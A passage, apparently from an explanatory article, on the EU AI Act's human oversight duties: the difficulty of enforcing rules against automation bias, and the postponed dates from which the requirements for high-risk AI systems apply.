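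Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, which is impossible for many decisions. They recommend that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.

These requirements don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, says the human oversight requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and job screening. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which could include an AI that reads chest scans, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.
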